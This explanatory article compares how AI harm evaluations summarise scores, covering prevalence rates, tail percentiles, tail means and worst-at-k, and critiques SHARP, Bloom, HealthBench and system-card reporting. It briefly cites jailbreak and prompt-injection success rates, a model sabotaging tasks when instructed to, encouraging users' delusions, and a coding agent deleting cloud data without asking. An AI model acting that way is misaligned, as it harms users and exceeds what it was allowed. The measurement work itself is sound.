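# Tail percentiles and prevalence rates as measures of harm in AI model evaluations

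## How are a model's outputs scored for harm, and how can the scores be summarised?

A harm evaluation measures how often an AI model produces outputs that could hurt someone, such as abuse of a group of people or practical help with a crime, and how harmful those outputs are. Developers run these tests before and after they release a model, and outside researchers use them to compare models or to see whether a safety measure works. Most of the models tested are large language models, which write text in reply to a prompt. One test can yield thousands of texts, too many for anyone to read in full, so evaluators give each text a score and summarise the scores in one or two figures. The choice of figure matters because the average can look harmless even when the worst few per cent of the texts are alarming.

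Evaluators first gather prompts, which they write themselves, copy from the web or have another model write. They send each prompt to the model being tested, once or many times. Repeating a prompt helps because a language model usually picks each word partly at random, so it may refuse a prompt on one try and give a harmful answer on another. A judge then gives each output a harm score, a number for how harmful it is on a stated scale. The judge can be a person, a classifier (a program trained to sort texts into categories) or a second language model that follows written scoring instructions, known as a rubric.

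*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source tool in which language models do nearly all of the work. The researcher describes a behaviour, such as encouraging a user's delusions. One model generates scenarios that might bring out the behaviour, a model plays the user in each scenario, and a judge model scores the whole conversation from 1 to 10 for how much of the behaviour it contains.

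### Three scales

Harm scores on different scales can look alike but mean different things. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) took its scores from the Perspective API, a commercial detector of rude or disrespectful comments that returns a number from 0 to 1. The API's developers calibrated this number as a probability, so about 80% of texts scored 0.8 should be toxic. This kind of score expresses confidence that a text belongs to a category, not how severe the text is, so a mild insult that everybody would call rude could well score higher than a veiled threat that readers disagree about.

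Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, wanted to know how much an answer would help a malicious user. Their subject was jailbreaks, prompts built to get around a model's safety training. Their human raters, and a small judge model that they trained, rate each answer from 1 (a refusal, or useless) to 5 (all the help a competent model could give). Rescaling turns the ratings into five values: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. A second version of the judge uses a general-purpose language model and combines three ratings:

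score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 0 or 1, and the other two are five-point ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so the result can take nine values. A score of 0.5 on either version means a middling amount of help, whereas a Perspective API score of 0.5 means a 50% chance that the text is toxic at all.

A 1 to 10 rubric like Bloom's leaves more to the judge, and a rubric's wording can change scores a lot. *HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) gave the same judge model, GPT-4o, two published rubrics and had it score answers unrelated to the harmful request. With the StrongREJECT rubric, the highest score among three such answers to each request, averaged over requests, was 0.22 on a 0 to 1 scale. With a rubric that had vaguer relevance requirements, it was 4.41 on a 1 to 5 scale, or about 0.85 when rescaled to 0 to 1.

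### Why the steps on a scale may be unequal

Rubric scores are ordinal, which means that a higher score indicates a more harmful output, but equal differences in score don't necessarily indicate equal differences in harm. For example, an answer scored 2 might be curt and one scored 3 rude, while an answer scored 8 might give incomplete instructions for a crime and one scored 9 might give instructions that work.

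Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, estimated such gaps for nine language models that rated social media comments on a ten-question hate speech survey. They used a Rasch model, which explains each choice between neighbouring answers by four quantities:

log odds of answer k over answer k − 1 = hatefulness of the comment − difficulty of the question − severity of the rater − threshold for answer k

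On a working scale, the thresholds rise with k, though not necessarily evenly. They did rise for questions about sentiment and respect, but they were out of order for dehumanisation, violence and genocide, so a higher answer to those questions did not reliably indicate a more hateful comment. Scales fitted to the models' ratings and to people's ratings also diverged at this severe end. The two scales ranked the comments similarly (a rank correlation of 0.916), but agreed much less on the distances between them.

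Judges also differ in which parts of a scale they use most. In *StereoTales* (2026), language models rating the harmfulness of stereotypes avoided the upper end of the scale, which people used more freely. By contrast, *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that ratings of answer quality bunched near the top of a 1 to 10 scale. Raters can still disagree when a scale has more points. In *PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harm in 150 prompts from 0 to 100, with an example showing what each end meant, and they disagreed most about prompts of middling to high harm.

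Averages can mislead when the steps between scores represent unequal increases in harm. Suppose that every output of one model scores 4, while a second model scores 1 on 70% of its outputs and 9 on the other 30%. The means are 4 and 3.4, so the second model looks safer. But if a 9 represents much more harm than the number suggests, it might be replaced with 20. The outputs stay in the same order, yet the second model's mean rises to 6.7 and it now looks more harmful. Its share of outputs in the top category is 30% under either numbering, because counting outputs above a cutoff uses only the order of the scores. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that treating ordinal scores as evenly spaced produces systematic reversals in estimated effects, which collecting more data does not correct.

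Evaluators average harm scores even though an average requires the distances between scores to be meaningful, as well as their order. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) treats its risk scores as ordinally meaningful but compares models by averages, including averages over the worst outputs. *Interpreting Results*, part of Meridian Labs' documentation for the auditing tool Petri, advises users to look at differences between runs instead of absolute scores out of ten. This helps if a judge is uniformly strict or lenient, but the difference between two averages is still meaningful only if the steps between scores are equal.

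### The output population

Any figure computed from harm scores describes the set of outputs it covers, called the output population. The prompts, their mix and the number of samples per prompt determine this population, so calling the figure a property of "the model" is imprecise and sometimes misleading.

A model's measured rate of harm depends heavily on the prompts. Gehman and colleagues sampled 25 continuations of each prompt from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and counted the prompts with at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or higher. The share was 88% for toxic prompts and 48% for non-toxic ones. The dataset has 21,744 toxic prompts and 77,272 non-toxic ones, so the pooled share is about 57%. With equal numbers of each, it would have been 68% for the same model, judge and cutoff.

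The number of samples per prompt matters just as much. Let p be the query-level harm probability, the chance that a fixed prompt yields a harmful output when the model answers it once. The chance of at least one harmful output in k independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, apply this formula to a published comparison of two jailbreak methods, one with a reported success rate of 89% using 392 tries per prompt and the other with 31% using one try. With 392 tries, a prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. When Chouldechova and colleagues reran part of the experiment, the single-try success rate stayed near 20% under most sampling settings, but the rate of at least one success in 49 tries rose as the sampling became more random.

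They also examined what the prompts asked for. One widely cited benchmark has ten supposedly forbidden prompts about political activities. They judged that a compliant answer would clearly break the provider's policy for one of these, be borderline for seven, and be plainly acceptable for two. A high rate on prompts like these is poor evidence of harm, even if it is calculated precisely.

When a model plays the user, the choice of that model also affects the population. Gupta and colleagues instructed some target models to show odd traits, such as growing more cheerful over a conversation, and compared them with unaltered versions. The average scores of the cheerful model and its unaltered version differed by about one point out of ten when GPT-5 played the user, and by about six when the other models they tried did. Gupta and colleagues therefore ask anyone who cites a figure to include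 the configuration that generated the scenarios, and Meridian Labs makes the same request for *Petri Bloom*, a later implementation.

### Five summaries of one set of scores

Population A is a made-up example that shows how the common summaries behave. It has 1,000 outputs scored from 1 to 10, of which 980 score 1 and 20 score 9. An output counts as harmful if it scores at or above the harm cutoff, which is 7. In the table, n is the number of outputs, s₁ to sₙ are their scores, q is a level such as 0.95, and c is the harm cutoff.

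| Summary | Formula | Population A |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (s₁ + … + sₙ) / n | 1.16 |
| Tail percentile | lowest score x for which (number of scores ≤ x) / n is at least q | P95 = 1; P99 = 9 |
| Tail mean | average of the highest (1 − q) × n scores | 4.2 for the worst 5% |
| Prevalence | (number of scores ≥ c) / n | 2% |
| Expected maximum of k samples | average of max(S₁, …, Sₖ) over random draws of k outputs | 4.17 for k = 25 |

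P95 is 1 because 98% of the outputs score 1 or less, which is more than the required 95%. P99 is 9 because 98% is less than the required 99%, and the remaining outputs all score 9. The worst 5% is 50 outputs, made up of the 20 that score 9 and 30 that score 1, so the tail mean is (20 × 9 + 30 × 1) / 50 = 4.2.

The percentile and the tail mean come from finance, where they are called value at risk and expected shortfall (or conditional value at risk, CVaR). Acerbi and Tasche (2001) explain in *Expected Shortfall* that the percentile gives the smallest loss among the worst 5% of cases, while the tail mean gives the average loss among them. The percentile therefore doesn't depend on how large the losses beyond it are. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) writes the tail mean as the average of all the percentiles from the chosen level up.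 In population A, the percentiles from 95 to 98 equal 1 and those from 98 to 100 equal 9, so the average is (3 × 1 + 2 × 9) / 5, again 4.2.

A common shortcut for the tail mean is to average every score at or above the percentile, and the formula in *SHARP* has this form. The shortcut works where scores seldom tie, but it can fail on coarse scales, where many scores are equal. In population A, P95 is 1 and every output scores at least 1, so the shortcut averages all 1,000 outputs and returns 1.16. Acerbi and Tasche's definition removes the surplus tied cases, so that only the worst 5% are averaged. Ties also affect the percentile. Exactly 98% of population A scores 1, so P98 is 1 by the definition in the table but 9 by another standard definition, which requires more than 98% of scores to be at or below the percentile. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* proves that the tail mean does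 not depend on which of these definitions is used, so the mean of the worst 2% is 9 under both.

Prevalence and percentiles can both be read from the exceedance curve, which plots the share of outputs scoring at or above each possible cutoff. For population A, the curve is at 100% for a cutoff of 1, 2% for every cutoff from 2 to 9, and zero for 10. An evaluator can pick a cutoff and read off the prevalence, or pick a share of outputs and read off the corresponding percentile score. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) recommends that evaluators publish the full distribution of judge scores and the share of outputs that reach each of a range of cutoffs, which amounts to publishing this curve.

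Unlike the other summaries, the expected maximum depends on k as well as on the scores. For random draws from population A it is 1 + 8 × (1 − 0.98ᵏ), which gives 1.16 for one draw and 7.94 for a hundred. Evaluators usually take the maximum within each prompt and then average over prompts, so the result also depends on how the harmful outputs are distributed across prompts. If population A came from 40 prompts with 25 samples each, the average maximum would be 1.2 with all 20 nines in a single prompt and 5 with the nines in 20 different prompts, although prevalence would be 2% in both cases.

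### An early pairing

Evaluators have long reported both how bad the worst outputs are and how often outputs cross a threshold. In 2020, Gehman and colleagues generated 25 continuations of each prompt. To measure how toxic the worst output would be, they reported the expected maximum toxicity over the 25, which for GPT-2 was 0.75 on toxic prompts and 0.51 on the rest. To measure frequency, they reported the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation among the 25.

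The maximum is the highest of 25 classifier probabilities, so it reflects the classifier's confidence at least as much as the severity of the toxicity. It also grows with the number of samples. When five models wrote without a prompt, all passed an expected maximum of 0.5 within 100 outputs, and most passed 0.9 within 1,000. The share is the percentage of prompts that give at least one toxic continuation in 25. If 48% of prompts do, the prevalence among all continuations could be anything from 1.9% (one toxic continuation for each of those prompts) to 48% (all 25).

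*PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024) used the same two measures in a multilingual test and added the plain average, but it drew ten samples per prompt, so its figures are not comparable with those from 2020. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, call Perspective API the de facto standard for automated toxicity measurement. New comparisons on the original scale will soon be impossible, because the API stays active only until December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

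## What do current evaluations report, and why do some researchers want tail statistics?

Most current evaluations report how often a model does something wrong. The evaluator decides what counts as a failure and publishes the failure rate. Averages are also common. Fewer evaluations report how bad the worst outputs get, and percentiles of harm scores seem to be rare.

### Rates from tests and from real use

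The main figure from the automated tool Bloom is a prevalence rate. Gupta and colleagues call it the elicitation rate and define it as the share of conversations that the judge scores at 7 or more out of 10. They measured it for 16 models and four behaviours, including encouraging a user's delusions and sabotaging a long task when instructed to. For each model and behaviour, they generated three sets of 100 conversations and reported the standard deviation across the three rates. Bloom can also report the average score.

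The elicitation rate counts all conversations that score 7 or higher equally, so a disagreement between judges affects it only when their scores fall on opposite sides of that cutoff. Gupta and colleagues compared 11 judge models with human labels on 40 transcripts, and the best of them, Claude Opus 4.1, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores. It agreed with people most consistently at the low and high ends of the scale, which gives more reason to trust its scores in clear cases than near the cutoff. When they ran each scenario five times, the scores also varied most in scenarios with middling averages, which are the most likely to land on either side of 7.

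Bloom's rates describe conversations that a model has built to bring out a behaviour, so a rate of 20% doesn't mean that one in five ordinary conversations goes wrong. The rates are more useful for comparisons. Gupta and colleagues tested models altered to show ten unusual traits, such as the cheerfulness described earlier, and ran 50 conversations with each altered model and its unaltered version. The elicitation rate distinguished the altered model from the unaltered one for nine of the traits. The exception was self-promotion, which the unaltered model showed about as often. Small suites can miss rare behaviours entirely. A behaviour that occurs in 1% of conversations will be absent from 37% of suites of 100 conversations. A percentile wouldn't help much here, because P99 of 100 scores is the second highest score.

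MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, converts the rate of violating replies into a grade. Its AILuminate safety benchmark covers 12 hazard categories with more than 24,000 prompts per language, half of them public for practice and half private for the official test. The tested system gives one reply to each prompt, and a group of evaluator models decides whether the reply violates the benchmark's standard. The grade depends mostly on how the system's violation rate compares with that of a reference system.

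| Grade | Violating responses |
|---|---|
| Poor | More than 3 times as many as the reference system |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times as many |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many |
| Very Good | Less than 0.5 times as many |
| Excellent | Under 0.1% of responses |

According to MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, the reference combines results from two of the best-scoring small open-weight models, which anyone can download. The grade can therefore change even if the tested system doesn't. For example, if the reference violates the standard in 2% of its responses and a tested system does so in 0.8%, the system earns Very Good. If better small models later bring the reference down to 0.6%, the same system has 1.33 times as many violations as the reference and earns only Good. Only Excellent has a fixed threshold, which works out to fewer than 12 violations on 12,000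 prompts. None of the grades depends on how severe the violations are.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rates from real use. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how often ChatGPT users show signs of a mental health crisis or unhealthy attachment. Anthropic has published rates for conversations that may disempower users.

| Sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
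|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning, thoughts or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The suicide figure for users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. More importantly, the table describes only the users and doesn't measure whether ChatGPT's replies were harmful. OpenAI gives only relative changes for replies in real use. It estimates that an update cut the share of replies falling short of its guidelines by 65% for mental health, 65% for suicide and self-harm, and about 80% for emotional reliance. Without a starting rate, a reader can't tell whether a 65% cut took the share from 30% to 10.5% or from 1% to 0.35%.

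The same update had quite different measured effects on other sets of conversations. On tests of more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations each, the share of compliant replies rose from 27% to 92% for mental health, from 77% to 91% for suicide and self-harm, and from 50% to 97% for emotional reliance. Failures therefore fell by 89%, 61% and 94%. Clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o found 39%, 52% and 42% fewer undesired answers in the same three areas. The prompts, judges and baselines all differ, so these figures are not interchangeable.

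OpenAI warns that when events are this rare, small differences in how it measures them can greatly change the figures. Rarity also makes the usual percentiles uninformative. If every message had a score for signs of psychosis or mania, even P99.9 would fall among messages with no such signs, because only 0.01% have them.

### The worst of several answers

HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations, includes a worst-case measure called worst-at-k, which shows how far the score falls if one keeps only the worst, or lowest-scoring, of k answers to each question. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that the test uses 5,000 conversations developed with 262 doctors, and that GPT-4.1 marks each answer against medical criteria. OpenAI's o3 model averaged 0.60, while the earlier GPT-4o averaged 0.32.

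*A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) applies the measure to another medical test and spells out the calculation. The tested model answers each of 60 cases ten times. For each case, the evaluator draws k of the ten scores without replacement and keeps the lowest, then averages these lowest scores over the cases:

worst-at-k = average over cases of min(s₁, …, sₖ)

This is the expected maximum from *RealToxicityPrompts*, but with the lowest score in place of the highest. For example, suppose nine answers to a case score 0.8 and one scores 0.2, for an average of 0.74. A draw of k answers includes the low-scoring one with probability k/10, so the expected worst score is 0.8 − 0.06k. It is 0.5 when k is 5, and 0.2 when k is 10. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey, reports a worst-case drop of a third on HealthBench. A drop of that size from o3's average would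 leave 0.40.

Worst-at-k shows whether a model answers the same question consistently, but it can miss questions that the model always gets badly wrong, because it averages scores across questions. If a model always scores 0 on 3 of the 60 cases and 0.9 on the other 57, its average is 0.855, and so is its worst-at-k for every k, since repeating a question never changes the score. But the mean of the worst 5% of all its answers, which come from the three failed cases, is 0.

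Tests of this kind still usually report the average as their main result. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) compares eight recent models on 610 mental health conversations, using mean scores from a panel of three judges. The means range from 0.568 to 0.627, and the 95% intervals of the top five models all overlap.

### What system cards report

A system card, or model card, is a developer's description of a new model and how the developer tested it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports HealthBench results as averages adjusted for answer length. It reports most other safety results as rates, such as the share of replies to difficult prompts that comply with policy and the share of jailbreaks that the model refuses.

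To account for attackers who can try repeatedly, OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it avoids unsafe help in all n attempts. This takes the maximum harm over n attempts, with harm scored as yes or no. The security company Gray Swan took a similar approach to instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads. It estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attacks in a scenario would succeed against GPT-6 Astra, and a 27.0% chance for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

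The card's closest description of a tail comes from a simulation of coding work. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its own staff, had both models continue them, and used a monitor model to grade misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

| Severity | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
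|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 13.62% | 19.46% |
| 3 | 0.063% (34 flags) | 0.135% (73 flags) |
| 4 | None | None |

These figures give several points on each model's exceedance curve. If each task counts once, at its highest severity, P95 and P99 are each level 1 or 2 for both models, so they may not distinguish the two. P99.9 would distinguish them because it is 3 for GPT-5.6 Sol and lower for GPT-6 Astra, but the counts already show that GPT-6 Astra has 53% fewer flags at level 3.

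The other large developers also favour rates. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports how often the model responds harmlessly to harmful requests and how often it refuses benign ones. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* gives automated safety results as changes in percentage points from an earlier model, such as −0.33% for text safety. A change that small could matter far more if the earlier failure rate was 0.5% than if it was 10%, and readers can't tell the earlier rate from the change alone. None of these headline figures is a percentile of harm scores, so a developer who reported P95 or P99 would depart from normal practice.

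### The case for looking at the tail

The best argument for tail statistics is that an average and a rate can both miss a difference in severity. The made-up population A from earlier has 980 outputs that score 1 and 20 that score 9. Population B has 940 that score 1, 40 that score 2 and 20 that score 7.

| Summary | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| Prevalence at a cutoff of 7 | 2% | 2% |
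| P99 | 9 | 7 |
| Mean of the worst 2% | 9 | 7 |

If a 7 is a vague outline of how to commit a crime and a 9 is a set of working instructions, the developer of model A has a more urgent problem. The mean doesn't show this because model B's ordinary outputs are slightly worse, which offsets its milder failures. The prevalence rate doesn't show it because both kinds of failure are past the cutoff. A second cutoff at 9 would show the difference, with a prevalence of 2% for A and zero for B, but the evaluator would have to think of placing one there, whereas a tail statistic shows the difference without it.

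Abhishek and colleagues add that some harms are irreversible. Their examples are models that help decide who gets medical care, a job or welfare payments. Many good answers to other people don't undo one severe failure in these settings, but an average lets them offset it. Scale also matters, because a fault in one output in 100,000 will appear ten times a day in a service that produces a million outputs a day. The concern about scale supports a rate with a high cutoff just as well as a tail mean, because it only requires that rare severe cases be counted.

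Nitsure and colleagues made an early version of the case in 2024, in work on risk-aware benchmarking. A common way to rank models across many metrics was the mean win rate, which is how often a model beats the others on average. It does not measure how badly a model loses. They instead compared whole distributions using second-order stochastic dominance, a test from economics. One model dominates another if the average of its worst outputs is at least as good as the other's, whatever share of outputs counts as "worst", from the bottom 1% up to all of them. The resulting rankings differed from those by mean win rate. But because a win rate discards the size of every difference, this result does not show whether an ordinary mean would have missed much.

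### Does the mean hide tail risk in SHARP?

SHARP, published in January 2026, is a more direct test because it reports both an ordinary mean and a tail mean for the same scores. Abhishek and colleagues gave 901 socially sensitive prompts to 11 models and collected one answer per prompt from each model. Three judge models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) scored the answers without knowing which model had written them. The scores covered four kinds of harm: bias, unfair treatment, ethical problems and unreliable information.

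Several steps turn these scores into one number per answer. For each kind of harm, a formula combines the three judges' scores in a way that leans towards the harshest judge. If two judges give 0.1 and the third gives 0.7, the plain average is 0.3 but the combined score is 0.5. The four combined scores, b, f, e and k, then produce an overall harm score H and a "log-risk" L:

H = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − f)(1 − e)(1 − k)

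L = −log(1 − H)

Adding a tiny constant keeps the logarithm finite. The logarithm spreads out values near the top of the scale. An answer with 0.5 for all four kinds of harm has an H of 0.94 and an L of 2.8, while one with 0.9 for all four has an H of 0.9999 and an L of 9.2. The main metric is the average L among the worst 5% of a model's answers.

| Model | Mean log-risk | Mean of the worst 5% (95% interval) |
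|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.16 | 1.69 (1.31 to 2.00) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.46 | 3.50 (3.15 to 3.83) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.45 | 3.78 (3.30 to 4.25) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.56 | 3.87 (3.48 to 4.27) |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.59 | 3.90 (3.34 to 4.67) |
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 4.52 (4.07 to 4.94) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.21 | 5.29 (4.95 to 5.61) |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1.30 | 5.73 (5.11 to 6.49) |
| Mistral Large | 1.32 | 5.99 (5.28 to 6.88) |
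| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.97 | 7.93 (6.65 to 9.33) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.15 | 8.40 (6.89 to 10.17) |

Abhishek and colleagues conclude that means hide the risk in the tail, but their own results don't support this well. The two columns rank the models in the same order, except that the adjacent Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet swap places. These two models' intervals overlap on both measures.

They also state that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in the tail, but no pair in the table does. Wherever one model's tail mean is at least twice another's, its ordinary mean is at least 2.8 times as high. One of their examples compares Claude Sonnet 4.5 with DeepSeek Chat and Mistral Large, whose means are about eight times as high as Claude's. In an appendix they describe a "decision flip" between gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek Chat, but these models rank seventh and eighth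 by both measures, and the 95% interval for the difference between their tail means includes zero.

They are right that the absolute differences between models are larger in the tail, where the means span 6.7 units, compared with 2.0 for the ordinary means. But the relative differences are smaller in the tail. The worst model's ordinary mean is about 14 times the best model's, while its tail mean is only 5 times as high. Neither comparison is very informative, because both depend on the stretched logarithmic scale. Without the logarithm, ten of the 11 models have tail means between 0.96 and 1.00 on the 0 to 1 scale, so the tail hardly distinguishes them.

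The close agreement may be partly because log-risk already gives extra weight to severe answers, through both the judge formula and the logarithm. The mean in the table is therefore more sensitive to the tail than a typical average score. But the mean of H, which leaves out the logarithm, gives a similar ranking, reversing two neighbouring pairs relative to the tail ranking while mean log-risk reverses one.

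Some other choices matter at least as much as the switch from the mean to the tail mean. Averaging the worst 10% or 2.5% instead of the worst 5% also reverses one pair. Leaving out either the Claude judge or the Gemini judge reverses three pairs, more than the switch does, but leaving out the GPT-5.1 judge changes nothing.

Abhishek and colleagues suggest that buyers set a limit on the tail mean and exclude every model above it. Five models pass a limit of 4, and the same five pass a limit of 0.6 on mean log-risk. The two approaches can differ only if the tail limit falls between 3.50 and 3.78, which would admit Gemini 1.5 Pro and exclude Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For these 11 models and these prompts, the mean would have led to nearly the same decisions, although averages can miss the tail in other cases, as populations A and B show.

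The tail was more informative about the kinds of harm. For Llama 3.1 405B, unreliable information had the highest mean score of the four kinds, 0.40 against 0.31 for bias. But among the model's worst 5% of answers, bias accounted for 39% of the log-risk and unreliable information for 19%. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, unreliable information contributed the most in the tail, at 33%. A developer who looked only at averages might work on the wrong problem first, which is a stronger reason to examine the tail than anything in the rankings.

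### Tiers instead of ranks

Each tail mean is the average of about 45 answers, or 5% of the 901. To estimate the uncertainty, Abhishek and colleagues used a bootstrap. They drew 901 prompts at random from the original set, allowing repeats, recalculated every figure, and did this 10,000 times. The intervals in the table contain the middle 95% of the results. They reflect uncertainty from the choice of prompts, but not how much a model's answers to the same prompt would vary, because each model answered each prompt only once.

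Because many intervals overlap, Abhishek and colleagues recommend sorting models into risk tiers and treating models in the same tier as interchangeable. This is sensible, but the tiers are hard to draw. Claude Sonnet 4.5 clearly belongs in its own tier. Among the next five models, the intervals of neighbouring models overlap, but those of the two models at the ends, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, don't. Putting these two in the same tier would ignore a detectable difference.

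SHARP notes in an appendix that overlapping intervals are a poor test of whether two models differ. Because every model answered the same prompts, it is better to calculate the difference between two models in each bootstrap draw and check whether the 95% interval for that difference excludes zero. By this test, 44 of the 55 pairs of models have distinguishable tail means. A test that compares two models' answers prompt by prompt over the whole set separates 48 pairs. The two tests measure different things, but the second has more data because it uses all 901 answers, while the first depends on 45. Tail means also do slightly worse when judged by simple overlap, with 14 overlapping pairs compared with 11 for ordinary means.

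### Why finance moved from a percentile to a tail mean

SHARP uses a tail mean instead of a percentile, and banking regulators have made the same choice. International rules used to base the capital a bank must hold against trading losses on its 99% value at risk, the P99 of its losses. In 2016 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes these rules, adopted a standard that replaced this figure with 97.5% expected shortfall, the mean of the worst 2.5% of losses.

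The main reason was that the percentile doesn't reflect the size of losses beyond it. A trade that loses nothing 99.1% of the time and $100 million the other 0.9% has a 99% value at risk of zero, which would still be zero if the possible loss were $1 billion. Its 97.5% expected shortfall would rise from $36 million to $360 million. A bank that needs capital only against its value at risk has a reason to make such trades. An AI developer who had to keep P99 below a limit would face a similar temptation, because making the worst 1% of outputs less harmful wouldn't improve the figure.

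Value at risk has a second defect, which appears when a bank adds up its positions. If the bank makes two such trades and they are independent, the chance that at least one loses money is 1.8%. That is above 1%, so the combined value at risk is $100 million, even though each trade's is zero. Combining independent trades should not create measured risk where there was none, and with expected shortfall it never does. The defect matters less in an AI evaluation that pools the outputs from two sets of prompts, because pooling does not add their scores together. If P99 is 1 in each set, it is also 1 in the pool. The defect would return if an evaluator added up the harm that one user encounters over many conversations.

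The Committee lowered the level from 99% to 97.5% when it replaced value at risk with expected shortfall. For normally distributed losses, the two figures are almost the same, with 99% value at risk at 2.33 standard deviations above the mean and 97.5% expected shortfall at 2.34. The gap is wider when extreme losses are more common. For a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard model of such losses, value at risk is 4.54 and expected shortfall is 5.04 in the distribution's own units. The change therefore raises capital requirements mainly when the tail is heavier than a normal distribution's.

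Regulators still use a percentile, value at risk, in the part of the rules that checks a bank's forecasts against its actual losses, because anyone can count the days on which the loss exceeded the forecast. A forecast of the average loss over rare days is harder to check.

The argument for the tail mean is also weaker for AI outputs than for bank losses. Banks measure losses in money, so an average of large losses has a clear meaning. Harm scores have no such unit, and a tail mean depends on the spacing between scores at the severe end of the scale, where Sachdeva and Boudol found that models' and people's ratings diverged.

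## When does a tail percentile put a model or its outputs in the wrong class?

Developers often use harm scores to decide which outputs are harmful, so that a filter can block similar ones, or whether a model is safe enough to release. Tail percentiles make both decisions quick. An evaluator can label the worst 1% of outputs as harmful, or approve a model if its P99 is below some limit. Either rule can give the wrong answer even when the judge makes no mistakes and the sample is too large for chance to matter.

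### Labelling the worst 1% of outputs as harmful

Suppose an evaluator ranks 10,000 outputs by harm score and labels the top 100 as harmful. Precision is the share of labelled outputs that are truly harmful, and recall is the share of truly harmful outputs that the evaluator labels. Let w be the share of all outputs that the evaluator labels, here 1%, and let π be the share of all outputs that are truly harmful.

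If the ranking is perfect, every harmful output stands above every harmless one. The correctly labelled outputs then make up a share of all outputs equal to w or π, whichever is smaller. Dividing by w gives the precision, and dividing by π gives the recall:

highest possible precision = π / w if π is smaller than w, otherwise 100%

highest possible recall = w / π if π is larger than w, otherwise 100%

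Real judges rank imperfectly, so their labels will usually do worse than this.

| Truly harmful share (π) | Harmful outputs in 10,000 | Highest possible precision | Highest possible recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 | 1% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 10% | 100% |
| 1% | 100 | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 500 | 100% | 20% |
| 20% | 2,000 | 100% | 5% |

An evaluator might rank 10,000 outputs by harm score and label the top 1% harmful. Even if every harmful output ranks above every harmless one, the labels can be wrong. When 0.1% of outputs are harmful, the evaluator labels all ten of them, along with 90 harmless ones. When 5% are harmful, all 100 labels are correct, but 400 other harmful outputs go unlabeled. The labels identify exactly the harmful outputs only if 1% of outputs are harmful, and the evaluator can't know that without measuring the prevalence.

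Real rates can be far above or below 1%. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal planning or thoughts, so if the top 1% of messages were labeled as containing them, at least 95% of those labels would be wrong. In OpenAI's deliberately difficult mental health conversations, 8% of the updated model's replies fell short of the company's guidelines, so labeling only the worst 1% as failures would miss at least seven in eight of the failing replies.

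The labels also don't track progress. If a safety fix cuts the share of harmful outputs from 1% to 0.1%, the evaluator still labels 1% of outputs, and precision falls from 100% to 10%. With a fixed harm cutoff, the number of labelled outputs would fall along with the harm.

Taking the worst 1% is still a sensible way to choose which outputs people should read. If 0.1% of 10,000 outputs are harmful and the ranking is perfect, someone who reads the top 100 will find all ten harmful outputs, while someone who reads 100 at random will probably find none. But the other 90 outputs in the top 100 are harmless, so a high rank doesn't prove that an output is harmful.

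### Approving or rejecting a model by its percentile

Three made-up populations of 1,000 outputs each illustrate how a tail percentile can put a whole model in the wrong class. Population A, from earlier, has 980 outputs that score 1 and 20 that score 9. Population C has 900 that score 1 and 100 that score 6, and population D has 992 that score 1 and eight that score 10. The harm cutoff is 7.

| Summary | Population A | Population C | Population D |
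|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.16 | 1.50 | 1.07 |
| P95 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| P99 | 9 | 6 | 1 |
| Prevalence at a cutoff of 7 | 2% | 0% | 0.8% |
| Mean of the worst 1% | 9 | 6 | 8.2 |

Population D looks safest by the mean and by P99, and it ties with A by P95. C is the safest by prevalence and by the tail mean. D's P99 is 1 because 99.2% of its outputs score 1, which is more than the 99% needed. The other eight outputs could have any score without changing P99, so D is as safe by P99 as a model that never produces anything harmful.

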